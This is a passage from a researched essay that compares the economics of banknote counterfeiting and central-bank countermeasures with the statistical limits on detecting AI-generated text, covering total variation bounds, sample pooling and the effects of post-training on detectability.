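The passed rate is highest for medium-value notes. Small notes aren't worth forging, and people check large ones so carefully that the rate falls, even though the fakes are better.

In the same example, if new equipment cuts the cost of forging notes of any given quality to a quarter, counterfeiters double the quality of their notes and people double their checking effort. The chance of noticing a fake stays the same, and the passed rate doubles. Cheaper forgery therefore leads to more fakes in the model, but the increase is by a smaller factor than the fall in cost.

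### The American evidence

Quercioli and Smith compared their predictions with Secret Service records of 5.6 million seized and 8.5 million passed counterfeit notes from 1995 to 2004, along with some earlier and later figures. The share of fakes that were passed rather than seized fell from 67% for the $5 note to 36% for the $100 note. More valuable notes are therefore riskier to pass, as the model predicts, but the $100 note is only about twice as risky as the $5 note, despite being worth twenty times as much.

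That fraction also gives a rough maximum for the black-market price of counterfeits. If counterfeiters break even and 36% of fake $100 notes pass, each note costs about $36 on average to make, including the expected punishment, and nobody would buy them for more than they cost to make. This estimate is close to at least one reported price. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korean Counterfeiting of U.S. Currency* (2009) cites a Korean reporter who found in 2006 that convincing fake dollars sold for about 40% of face value in a Chinese border town.

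Quercioli and Smith multiply the passed rate by the note's value to get the marginal cost of checking, which peaks at around a quarter of a cent, for the $100 note. A quick glance at most notes is enough to keep the passed rate low, provided people look a little longer when more money is at stake.

A less obvious test of the model is the share of fakes that shops and banks missed and the Federal Reserve caught. This share fell steadily from the $1 note to the $50 note, even though low-value fakes are usually the crudest and might seem the easiest to catch. The model explains this well, because hardly anyone bothers to check a $1 note. The $100 note was an exception, with a larger share than the $50.

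The evidence that the passed rate falls at high values is weaker. Between 1990 and 2007, the average annual rate was about 2 per million for the $1, 19 for the $5, 71 for the $10, 72 for the $20, 50 for the $50 and 81 for the $100, so the highest note had the highest rate. Quercioli and Smith cite the €500 as evidence of the fall, because its rate was less than a tenth of the €200's. But people rarely spend €500 notes, which would lower the annual rate however carefully they checked them. English figures fit the model only in some years. In 2025 the rate rose from about 5 per million for the £5 to 12 for the £10 and 63 for the £20, then fell to 15 for the £50, but in 2021 the £50's rate was nearly three times the £20's.

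Digital copying is the most relevant test case for AI detection because it made forgery much cheaper in a few years. Excluding notes from Colombia, where criminal groups printed high-quality fakes on offset presses, digital equipment went from a minor source of fake American $20 notes in 1995 to nearly the only source by 2004. Across all fake notes, the U.S. Treasury report puts the digital share by value at 0.5% in 1995 and 52% in 2005. By then, a beginner could buy the necessary equipment for less than $300.

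Counterfeiters also became much better at getting their notes into circulation. From 1970 to 1985, the authorities seized about 90% of recorded fakes before anyone could spend them. From 2000 to 2007, about 80% reached the public. Even so, the annual passed rate rose by only about 75% from 1970 and by a third from 1990. Quercioli and Smith put the overall share of fakes at about one note in 10,000.

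They attribute both changes to cheaper production, but this explanation is not entirely convincing. Their model predicts that counterfeiters will respond to lower costs by improving quality, but many inkjet fakes were worse than the offset prints they replaced. Another explanation, consistent with the zero-profit equation, is that home counterfeiters each make fewer notes. When *x* is smaller, a larger fraction of them must pass to cover costs and the risk of punishment. Small batches would also leave police with no large stockpiles to seize.

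Between 2000 and 2023, the value of counterfeits passed in the United States rose about two and a half times, while currency in circulation more than quadrupled, so the rate of counterfeiting fell. Judson thinks better notes and public education probably contributed to the fall, though nobody can say how much.

### Who could detect the supernote

Supernotes, the engraved $100 fakes attributed to North Korea, did not depend on careless recipients. The Secret Service has investigated them since 1989 and concluded that North Korea produced them with its government's full consent. The Congressional Research Service reports that North Korea denies this and that some observers and governments doubt it could make notes that good. The research service does consider it confirmed that North Korea passed them.

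Sources disagree about how well banks could detect these counterfeits. Quercioli and Smith say that banks cannot detect them. The U.S. Treasury report says that the Federal Reserve and other financial institutions around the world could detect them consistently because the notes had defects. Federal Reserve officials took a middle position, telling the GAO that the public had trouble with high-quality fakes but experienced bank tellers could recognise them.

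Events in Peru in 2005 suggest that detecting a supernote depended on who examined it. The Federal Reserve's Miami office found a large quantity of supernotes in deposits from Peruvian financial institutions. Secret Service agents then learned that cash-transport companies, not Peru's banks, were responsible for authenticating the notes. A trained examiner with good equipment could therefore catch a supernote that had already passed through a country's financial system.

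A weakness in the Treasury's assurance is that no count would include a note that fooled every check. Judson acknowledges that the estimates of fakes in circulation are based on the assumption that the Federal Reserve detects every counterfeit it receives, which counts of detected fakes cannot test.

Few supernotes turned up. People passed about $22 million of them between 1996 and 2005. In 2005 they made up 2.5% of the value of fakes passed in the United States, so although they were nearly perfect, they did less damage than the millions of mediocre fakes. They were also expensive, selling for $60 to $70 each in the Chinese border town.

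### When the person fooled pays for it

People check banknotes partly because they lose money if they accept a fake. Neither the Bank of England nor the Bundesbank replaces counterfeits, so whoever holds a fake when it is detected loses its full value. The U.S. Treasury report found that banks in many countries deduct missed fakes from tellers' pay. American tellers told Quercioli and Smith that they followed fixed procedures and had no incentive to examine large notes more closely. This may be why an unusually large share of fake $100 notes got as far as the Federal Reserve.

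Fung and Shao (2011), in *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange*, observe that several earlier models predict no counterfeiting at all, which is plainly wrong for countries such as Canada. In their own model, making notes more expensive to check tends to reduce counterfeiting, because sellers stay out of the market unless enough buyers have genuine money. Quercioli and Smith predict the opposite. Evidence from Canada's coloured notes can't show which prediction is right, because colour made the notes both easier to check and harder to copy.

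A 1997 model by the economist Yvan Lengwiler, summarised in the U.S. Treasury report, is more worrying because it allows only two stable outcomes, one with almost no counterfeiting and one in which fakes take over. A currency could then appear safe for years while forging became cheaper, then suddenly become unsafe. The American experience with inkjet printers fits Quercioli and Smith's gradual response better, but it covers only one large fall in costs.

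Much cheaper fakes therefore need not flood a system if the people who accept them lose money and can check more carefully. How far this applies to AI depends on how much cheaper fakes become. In the worked example above, a fourfold fall in the cost of quality doubled the passed rate, and a ten-thousandfold fall would multiply it by a hundred. The exact figures depend on invented cost curves, but in Quercioli and Smith's general result the share of fakes also rises as forgery gets cheaper.

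The closest AI equivalent to accepting a fake banknote is probably a company sending money because of a call in a cloned voice. The company bears the loss, so it has good reason to check by calling back on a known number. Someone who shares a fake photograph usually loses nothing, and most of the harm falls on the person it depicts or on other viewers. Quercioli and Smith also assume that nobody mistakes a genuine note for a counterfeit. With a text detector, checking harder can mean rejecting more genuine items, and people would then have to weigh those mistakes against the fakes they caught.

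## How central banks keep counterfeiting low

Shopkeepers and bank tellers do much of the checking, but a central bank decides what they look for, how long weak designs stay in use and what happens to the fakes they miss. Canada's central bank learned how much these decisions matter in the early 2000s, when the country's counterfeiting rate rose within a few years from a low level to one that was very high by international standards.

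### Canada's crisis and recovery

People in Canada accepted about 21,200 fake notes in 1992, according to the Bank of Canada, and counterfeiting stayed fairly low until the middle of the decade. In 1995 the federal government began cutting costs. Moxley and colleagues recall that the Bank's note-issuing department was asking for a new series, but debit cards were spreading and some commentators expected cash to disappear, so expensive research looked like a poor investment. The department did not get approval until 1997. The Bank had developed the foil patch itself, but this time it decided to buy security features from the banknote industry. It also aimed for notes that would cost no more over their lifetime than the old ones.

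Each of these choices was defensible, but together they left the Bank without a good replacement design when counterfeiters caught up. *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007), an assessment by the RCMP, Canada's national police, attributes the fake $100 notes that alarmed shops in 2001 to a single operation run by Wesley Weber. The Bank of Canada's *Affidavit regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada*, a model statement for use in court, puts the peak at about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes. About 10% of Canadian retailers, and around 15% of those between Windsor and Montreal, put up signs refusing the note.

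At that rate, a shop lost about four cents on average each time it took a $100 note without checking. The signs look like an overreaction, although shops near Weber's distributors faced a higher risk than average. According to the affidavit, a food shop with a 5% profit margin has to sell $2,000 of goods to make up for one fake $100 note.

Counterfeiters then turned to smaller notes. In 2004 the overall rate was 470 per million, but it reached 601 for the $20 and 1,292 for the $10. The $10 had weak features, which had replaced the ones the Bank originally planned.

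The Bank had adopted a new strategy in early 2002. It would issue better notes, teach people to check them, help police and prosecutors, and take older series out of circulation. It issued new $20, $50 and $100 notes, all in 2004, and for the first time showed each one to the public weeks or months before issue, so that shops could learn the design and manufacturers could adjust their machines. Two years later, 87% of the notes in active use, excluding the newly upgraded $5, came from the new series.

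| Year | Fakes passed in Canada | Fakes per million genuine notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2010 | 53,536 | 41 or fewer |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 |
| 2019 | 33,705 | about 15 |
| 2021 | 17,228 | 7 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 | 42,204 | about 17 |

The 2010 figure assumes at least as many genuine notes as in 2006, and the 2025 figure assumes about as many as in 2024. The Bank is still meeting its target of staying below 30 per million, but the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* show that the number of passed fakes nearly doubled in 2025 and the number seized more than tripled, to 154,622. Another doubling would take the rate past the target. An RCMP spokesperson said in ccentral.ca's *Counterfeit currency indicates a national trend* (2026) that the increase seemed to be continuing in 2026.

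### Which measures deserve the credit

The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* attributes the early drop in counterfeiting mainly to the new notes and to police closing several counterfeiting operations, with some help from stricter courts and better checking by retailers. Good evidence supports the role of the new notes. Nearly three-quarters of the fakes found between 2004 and 2006 imitated older series, even though those series were disappearing. The RCMP found that casual counterfeiters kept copying the old designs, and that their attempts at the new ones were often quite poor.

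The new features did not stop professionals. In June 2006 police in Toronto broke up a group that had counterfeited the new $10, $20, $50 and $100 notes and was responsible for over $9 million in fakes. The evidence here favours policing, because a few groups made a large share of the counterfeits. Fakes linked to one investigation in British Columbia made up about a fifth of the value of all those passed or seized in Canada in 2004. In Winnipeg, fakes dried up after police arrested a ringleader in 2005, though members of the same group had previously set up in a new location each time they got bail.

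Criminals may also have switched from counterfeiting to card fraud. By 2007 fraud with credit and debit cards was worth almost $400 million a year in Canada, a hundred times as much as counterfeiting, and the RCMP thought it reasonable to conclude that the boom in card fraud had caused the decline in fake notes. The evidence for this is mostly the timing and the impressions of investigators. This explanation is compatible with the others, since better notes and more arrests gave criminals reasons to prefer card fraud.

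The Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020) shows that the number of passed fakes fell by 90% between 2004 and 2010, before the 2011 arrival of the polymer notes that often get the credit for Canada's low rate. The number was slightly higher in 2014 than in 2010. Most of the next fall came in 2015, when the number of fakes made with copiers and laser printers dropped by 90%. That drop looks more like the end of one or two large operations than the gradual effect of a new material.

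Polymer probably helped more as the paper notes disappeared. According to the Bank of Canada, only about 37% of the fakes found in 2016 imitated polymer notes. By 2019 the share was 84%, and the number of fake polymer notes had more than quadrupled, to about 28,000. The counterfeiting rate then halved during the pandemic, when people made fewer payments in person. In *Counterfeit currency*, an article for police officers, Schroeder and Scott-Doornink (2023) credit polymer with much of the decline since 2011 but report that investigators had begun to find high-quality polymer fakes.

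It may be impossible to divide the credit exactly. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a report by a committee of scientists and engineers for the US government, describes counterfeiting as a flow. Someone prints fakes and perhaps stockpiles them, police seize some, shops refuse others, and the rest circulate until somebody removes them. In its simplest form,

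$$\text{fakes passed} = \text{fakes made} \times \text{share not seized} \times \text{share accepted}.$$

Halving each of the three terms would cut the number of passed fakes by seven-eighths, close to Canada's fall between 2004 and 2010. No single measure would have to be very powerful. Because the effects multiply, there is no unique way to divide the fall among the measures. The committee warned that nobody had validated its model well enough to base policy on it. The simple version also ignores counterfeiters who respond to one obstacle by printing more.

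### Five kinds of counterfeiter

The committee's earlier report, *Is That Real?* (National Research Council, 2006), sorted counterfeiters of US notes into five classes and listed the features that deter each.

| Class | How they make fakes | How they pass them | Features that deter them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Alter a genuine note by hand | In person | Security strip, fine lines, tiny print |
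| Opportunist | Home or office scanner and printer | In person or through friends | Paper, watermark, special inks, security strip, fine lines, tiny print |
| Petty criminal | The same, with specialist inks, papers and bleach | In person or through associates | Special inks, fine lines, tiny print |
| Professional | Offset presses and good imitations of controlled materials | Criminal networks | Machine-readable features |
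| State-sponsored | The processes the government itself uses | Legitimate businesses and criminals | Machine-readable features |

A security strip catches someone who turns a $10 note into a $100 note because the strip still identifies the note as a $10. It is less effective against a petty criminal who can imitate it. The 2006 report says that counterfeiters in the various classes had simulated or duplicated every feature on the US notes of the time. A feature therefore works by making a passable copy cost more than it is worth to a given class of counterfeiter.

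In 2005, opportunists and petty criminals produced about $31 million of the $56 million in fakes passed in the United States. The 2007 report considered the opportunists the most significant threat. They are typically about 18 and print a few notes at a time where they live or work, which makes them almost impossible to track. The defence therefore has to come from the note, the printer or the cashier rather than the police.

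Professional counterfeiters are easier to investigate because they need presses, materials, stockpiles and people to distribute their notes. In 2005, authorities outside the United States seized $12 million in fake dollars from foreign offset presses before anyone could spend them, while people passed less than $1 million of such notes there. Inside the United States, people passed $21 million of such notes and authorities seized only $1.3 million. Much of the difference is probably because authorities abroad reached stockpiles before distributors split them up, though the 2006 report also says that cash handlers abroad generally check dollars more carefully than American ones do.

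By late 2007 the RCMP was more worried about organised groups than about amateurs, while the American committee was more worried about amateurs. Both could have been right about their own country. Canada had just issued notes that amateurs could hardly copy, and the people still counterfeiting them were those with money and equipment.

### The law

Central banks also try to make the early stages of counterfeiting illegal. In Britain it is a crime to hold equipment or materials for making fakes, so police can act before anyone spends one. Reproducing any part of a Bank of England note, at any scale and on any material, requires the Bank's consent. The maximum sentence for counterfeiting offences is ten years in prison, according to the Bank.

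Such laws are most useful against counterfeiters who need to buy parts. Canadian border officers recently intercepted holographic stickers from China intended for fake notes, and found about $100,000 in counterfeits at a cargo facility near Toronto and a house in Nova Scotia.

It is harder to show that punishment deters counterfeiters. The Bank of Canada gives prosecutors its affidavit so that judges will treat counterfeiting as a serious crime, and it reported in 2006 that the courts had become less lenient. But one man caught in British Columbia in 2007 pleaded guilty and told police he meant to return to counterfeiting after prison. The American committee suggested telling young people that the Secret Service convicts more than 90% of counterfeiters. That figure presumably covers only those it brings to court, and someone who prints three $20 notes in a bedroom is unlikely to be among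 them.

### Checks for people, machines and the central bank

Designers give banknotes different security features for different kinds of check. *A Guide to Navigating Counterfeit Currency Trends in the US* (2025), from G+D, a company that supplies banknotes, describes three levels. Anyone can see or feel the first, such as a watermark or a foil stripe. Detecting the second, such as magnetic or fluorescent ink, requires an ultraviolet lamp or a sensor like those in cash machines. Only central banks and a few specialised bodies know how to check the third.

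The commissioners who examined British notes in 1819 thought it unsafe to depend on secrecy. Modern central banks use secret features, but they don't ask the public to rely on them. This also limits what counterfeiters can learn. They can buy a lamp or a note-checking machine and adjust a fake until it passes, but they can't test it against the central bank's own sensors. According to the 2007 report, supernotes could fool some note-checking machines but not the Federal Reserve.

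A secret check is useful only if notes return to someone who can perform it. In Canada, bank branches send worn and surplus notes to regional centres, which keep the good ones and pass the worn ones to the Bank of Canada. Sorting there limits how long fakes can circulate after shops and banks miss them. Machines that take in notes and pay them out again are a weak spot, because they may pay out notes that no person has looked at. The Bank of England therefore gives the companies that make and run cash machines a framework for testing whether their equipment meets minimum standards for authenticating notes.

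Fake notes also provide evidence about who made them. The US Secret Service classifies each one it receives by traces of its source and enters it in a database that police and banks around the world can use. In Canada, investigators found images on one group's computer that resembled those of another group, which suggested that the two were connected.

No similar system exists for checking AI-made text or pictures. Copies of a file do not wear out and return to an issuer, and most never reach anyone with a better test than the public has.

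### Copiers that recognise money

The Birds of Canada notes, first issued in 1986, had two features invisible to the public. One made commercial photocopiers recognise a banknote and block copying. The other, a digital watermark, had the same effect on most scanners and printers for personal computers. Both features reduce counterfeiting by preventing fakes from being made.

No central bank could keep counterfeiting low alone, because the same copiers and printers are sold everywhere. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which had 27 members by 2006, developed standard technologies and promoted their use. Central banks persuaded makers of copiers, scanners and image-editing software to add features that detect banknotes.

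Copy-blocking took years to spread because it needs both a mark on the note and a machine that detects it. A central bank can withdraw its notes, but it cannot recall every copier in a print shop, and even a good used colour copier cost about $35,000 in 2007. In the meantime, ink-jet printers became counterfeiters' usual tool, producing 81% of Canada's fake notes in 2004, according to the RCMP.

Counterfeiters can also get around copy-blocking in several ways. They can use an old machine, or one whose maker never joined the scheme. Once one counterfeiter has a good digital image, others can print from it without scanning a note, and by 2007 the RCMP thought such images had become a commodity in their own right. Offset presses print from plates and cannot recognise banknotes. Canadian police recorded 201 offset-printed fakes in 2014, less than 1% of the total, and 121,438 in 2025, or 62%.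 Large seizures inflate the recent figure, because professionals keep stockpiles. But ink-jet fakes also rose sevenfold in 2025, to about 68,000, so copy-blocking has not stopped even the ink-jet copying it was meant to prevent.

Watermarks on AI output have the same weakness against people who can get other tools.

### Replacing old notes

A new design protects people only as the old one disappears, because counterfeiters can keep copying whichever note is easiest. In 2016, five years after Canada issued its first polymer note, people found 1,432 fakes of a $100 note from the 1970s series. Moxley and colleagues also describe a spate of fakes in 2002 and 2003 that imitated a series long gone from normal use. But cashiers tend to look more closely at rare old notes they do not recognise.

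Jamaica set a firm deadline for its old cotton notes, which stopped being legal tender on 1 July 2025. By the end of the year, polymer made up almost 97% of the value of notes in circulation. Even so, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that most of the fakes found in 2025 were cotton notes, worth about three times as much as the polymer fakes. Some of those will date from the first half of the year, when cotton notes were still valid.

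Cost is a weaker reason for delay than it was in the 1990s. Canada's polymer notes cost 23 cents each when they replaced paper notes, which cost 10 cents, but they last about four times as long, so they are cheaper per year of use. Development cost the Bank of Canada close to $20 million. Banks, shops and the vending and gambling industries spent an estimated $100 million adapting their machines, which is a reason not to change designs too often.

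After the crisis, the Bank of Canada expected to issue new series more often than every 15 years. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, it plans to issue a new $20 note in early 2027 and a $5 note soon afterwards. It has only begun work on the security features for the $50 and $100, though the $100 accounted for 45% of the fakes that Canadians accepted in 2025.

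## The mathematical limits on telling generated from real

Passive detection relies on traces that nobody designed, unlike a banknote's security features, and even a perfect detector cannot extract more evidence than those traces contain. Statisticians can measure the amount of evidence and use it to calculate the lowest error rates that any detector, present or future, could reach.

### The best possible test

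Human writing and a generator's output can each be treated as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible text. An ideal detector has access to both distributions. It divides the probability that the generator would produce a given text by the probability that a person would, and flags the text if this likelihood ratio is high enough.

Suppose that every restaurant review belongs to one of four types.

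| Type of review | Share of human reviews | Share of generated reviews | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 4 |

A detector that flags types C and D catches 70% of the generated reviews and wrongly flags 30% of the human ones, a difference of 40 percentage points, which is the largest possible. Flagging B as well would catch another 20% of the generated reviews but wrongly flag another 30% of the human ones. Leaving out C would spare 20% of the human reviews but miss another 30% of the generated ones.

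That difference, 0.4, is the total variation distance between the two distributions, or TV for short. If *m*(*A*) and *h*(*A*) are the chances that a generated text and a human text fall in some set *A*, then

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A\,[\,m(A) - h(A)\,] = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |m(x) - h(x)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of machine text, *m*, and human text, *h*, is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Someone who guesses flags the same share of both kinds of text, so TV is the largest advantage over guessing that any detector can have. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves this standard result, known as Le Cam's lemma. A detector that flags the set *A* has a false-positive rate of *h*(*A*) and a false-negative rate of 1 − *m*(*A*). These add up to 1 − [*m*(*A*) − *h*(*A*)], which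 cannot be less than 1 − TV. The ideal detector reaches this minimum by flagging every text with a likelihood ratio above 1.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. The share of fakes that a detector catches can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. On a graph of one against the other, every detector's curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. AUROC is the area under the curve. The area above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

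$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

If TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

Even the ideal detector may fall short of this ceiling. In the restaurant example the ceiling is 0.82, but ranking the reviews by likelihood ratio gives an AUROC of 0.75. The ideal detector reaches the ceiling only if some generated texts are ones no person would write, some human texts are ones the generator would never produce, and every other text is equally likely from either. But its AUROC is never below (1 + TV)/2, so for a given TV it still falls within a fairly narrow range.

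| TV | AUROC of the ideal detector | Most fakes it can catch with 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 to 0.510 | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.55 to 0.595 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 50.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 to 0.995 | 90.5% |

Institutions that tolerate few false accusations can catch most fakes only if the distributions of real and generated content are very far apart. As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, catching 90% of fakes with a false-positive rate of 1% requires a total variation distance of at least 0.89.

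A detector's measured error rates also put a minimum on the total variation (TV) distance between human and machine-written text. Pangram's error rates of about 1% and 0.5% in Jabarian and Imas's test imply a TV of about 0.985 or more between the two sets of passages, so the theoretical bound did not limit the detectors' accuracy, at least in that test.

These limits apply to any two distributions, so they cover pictures and recordings as well as text. But they concern only the evidence in the item itself. A student's earlier drafts or a camera's signature can settle a case that the text or picture alone could not.

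Processing items, for instance by compressing photographs or translating essays, cannot make the distributions of real and generated items easier to separate. Suppose a detector did better on the processed versions than the best possible test does on the originals. Processing the originals and then running that detector would itself be a test on the originals, so it could not beat the best one. Statisticians call this the data-processing inequality. It also applies to a detector's own preprocessing, since reducing a text to a few statistics can lose evidence but not add any.

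The rule applies only when human and generated items go through the same processing. If cheaters are the only ones who run their essays through a paraphrasing program, the program may leave its own traces, and the distance could then increase or decrease.

### Many samples from one source

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the limit on a single item but reply that detectors often have several items to examine. Someone investigating a social media account can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts all come from the same source, small differences between generated and real text add up across them.

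Suppose the two distributions differ most on a set of posts that contains 30% of human posts and 40% of generated ones, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1. Among 1,000 independent posts, a human account would have about 300 in the set and a machine about 400. These counts would usually vary by only about 15 either way, so an investigator who sets the threshold at 350 will rarely be wrong.

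In general, with *n* independent samples and the threshold halfway between the two expected counts, the chance of error is at most exp(−*n*TV²/2) for each kind of source. The distance between whole collections of samples is therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}_n \ge 1 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}\right).$$

If the total variation (TV) distance between single real and generated samples is 0.1, the distance between sets of 1,000 samples is at least 0.987. If the TV distance is 0.01, reaching the same bound takes 100,000 samples. An account that posts 50 times a day would supply 1,000 posts in 20 days but would need about five and a half years to supply 100,000.

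Chakraborty and colleagues wrongly assume that the ideal detector always reaches Sadasivan's upper bound when they calculate how many samples a given AUROC requires. The mistake matters little to their conclusion, because a total variation distance of 0.987 guarantees that the ideal detector's AUROC is at least 0.993.

The guarantee can also be pessimistic. Suppose 10% of a machine's posts contained something no person would ever write, and the rest were indistinguishable from human posts. The TV would again be 0.1, but 44 posts would be enough to catch 99% of such machines without falsely accusing anyone. One generator can therefore be much easier to catch than another at the same distance from human writing.

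Combining samples doesn't help much with a single short item, such as a one-line review, because there is only one sample. Even ten independent samples can raise the total variation distance to at most ten times its original value, so ten posts with a distance of 0.01 each give a detector an advantage of no more than 0.1.

Each word of a text gives a detector a little more evidence, so longer texts are easier to classify. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) estimates that if a detector's false-positive rate stays fixed, its miss rate falls roughly as exp(−*nd*), where *n* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and *d* is the model's excess prediction error per token, compared with a perfect predictor of human text. If *d* is 0.01, this factor is about 0.6 for 50 tokens and under 1% for 500. These figures are only a rough guide, because the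 formula describes the long-run rate of decline. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing therefore depends on the length of the text, and may be small for tweets and large for essays by the same model.

Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that when a model writes a long text, the average surprise per token, as measured by that model, settles close to a value determined by the model's own probabilities. A long text whose average is not close to that value is therefore very unlikely to be the model's work. Only a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts meet this condition, but meeting it does not prove that the model wrote the text.

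The sentences of an essay, however, are not independent samples. A thousand copies of one sentence give a detector no more evidence than a single copy. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to texts with groups of related sentences, but their proof requires the dependence to be weak compared with the TV. For groups of 20 sentences and a TV of 0.1, the dependence must be below about 0.05, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the earlier sentences determine the expected content of the next. Sentences on one topic are probably more closely related than that. The numbers for independent posts should therefore not be applied to the sentences of one essay, although dependence does not make detection impossible.

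Their experiments do support the general idea that more text helps. In one, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed a bell curve, a second independent passage would raise it to only about 0.81, so something else in the experiment probably contributed to the increase.

### Whether training closes the gap

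The theorems do not establish how large the distance is or whether it is shrinking. Sadasivan and colleagues say they are assuming that more advanced models come closer to human text, and they support the assumption with two small experiments. In the first, they trained simple neural networks on artificial three-token sequences, and larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, they compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, with the kind of web text it had learned from, and again the larger models came closer. To make the calculation feasible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. By the data-processing inequality, this grouping can hide differences but not create them, so the comparison could have missed much of the real distance.

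Other writers think training must close the gap. The boldest version comes from Silva (2026), in *AI Learned to Write Like You. Detection Is Mathematically Impossible*. Language models learn by predicting the next token of human text. Their average prediction error is the sum of two parts: the inherent unpredictability of human text, which is fixed, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training that reduces the error therefore reduces KL, and a result called Pinsker's inequality says that

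$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}.$$

As the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of real and generated content approaches zero, so does the total variation (TV) distance, and the best possible detector's performance approaches that of random guessing. Ganie (2025) makes the same argument in *Uncertainty in Authorship* and calls detection impossible in the limit.

The mathematics is sound, but generators may still be far from the limit. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation distance (TV) of at most 0.1 only if the KL divergence for the whole text is at most 0.02, which is 0.00004 per token in a 500-token text. A KL divergence of 0.01 per token would add up to 5, and the inequality would then show only that TV is at most 1.58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. Developers also can't easily check how close they are to the limit, because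 nobody knows exactly how unpredictable human text is.

Silva also argues from scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as models grow. He cites estimates that KL shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) raised to a power between −0.07 and −0.34. Pinsker's limit on a detector's advantage shrinks with half that power. Halving the limit therefore requires a model about 60 times as large on the fastest estimate and about 400 million times as large on the slowest. The actual distance could fall faster than the limit, but the scaling laws don't show that it will.

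Silva objects to relying on more samples because a detector's advantage from *n* texts grows at most in proportion to √*n*, so a small difference per text would require "an astronomically large number of samples". He and Chakraborty's group agree on the mathematics, in which a detector may need four times as many samples when the difference halves. Whether the number is astronomical depends on how small the difference is.

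A bigger gap in the argument is that developers usually keep training a model after it has learned to predict text. As Tewari describes, they train it on pairs of instructions and good responses, then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. This post-training rewards a model for being useful and pleasing to raters rather than for matching the frequencies of human writing, and a company has no obvious reason to make its assistant misspell words as often as people do. Tewari notes that there is little theory about what post-training does.

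Experiments suggest that post-training often makes models' writing less like human text. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings from human texts, including news, fiction, college essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. A base model has learned only to predict text. Each continuation had to be within 20% of the length of the human original. The detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations but only 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

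They also checked, without relying on any detector, how much of each continuation matched a large collection of pre-2023 text word for word. In all five kinds of writing, the human originals had the longest matching runs on average, followed by the base models' continuations and then the post-trained models'.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, found a similar gap between the base version of the openly available Llama 3 8B and the version trained to follow instructions. GPTZero gave the base model's continuations of human-written sentences an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave them 98.8%. For the instruction-trained version, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model also matched the stylistic range of human English best, and one of the oldest models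 tested, another base model, did very well.

Text that looks human to today's detectors is not necessarily close to human text. These results therefore give convergence theorists only limited support, though they do suggest that pretraining brings models close to human text and only the later stages move them away. Commercial detectors learn from examples, and most of the AI text they need to catch comes from post-trained assistants. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports that a detector based on how much predictability varies within a text classified base-model writing with 97.33% accuracy. If half of the test texts were human, the total variation distance (TV) between human and base-model text was at least about 0.95. The same detector did better on post-trained models and made no errors on some of them, though the whole test used only 600 texts.

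Post-training does not make generated text easier for every detector to identify. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compared text that the same post-trained model wrote to specific instructions with text it wrote as a continuation. Zero-shot detectors, which use a language model's probabilities without training on labelled examples, performed much worse on the instructed text. People mostly use assistants by giving them instructions, so experiments based on continuations may make detection look easier than it is. The result concerns existing detectors, and a different test might find differences that they miss.

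The convergence theorems are conditional. Passive detection of single items fails if the distributions converge, but the proofs do not establish that they will. Better prediction makes models' output more like human text, while post-training and customer demands make it less so. A developer could reverse the latter effect by choosing to make a product sound human, and Sadasivan and colleagues note that an adversary could train a model to imitate a particular group of people. A developer could also deliberately make the distributions differ by adding a watermark.

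### Many kinds of writer

So far, this section has treated human writing as a single distribution. But students write differently from one another, and a teacher wants to know whether a particular student wrote an essay. Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that this variety limits detectors even if generators never improve.

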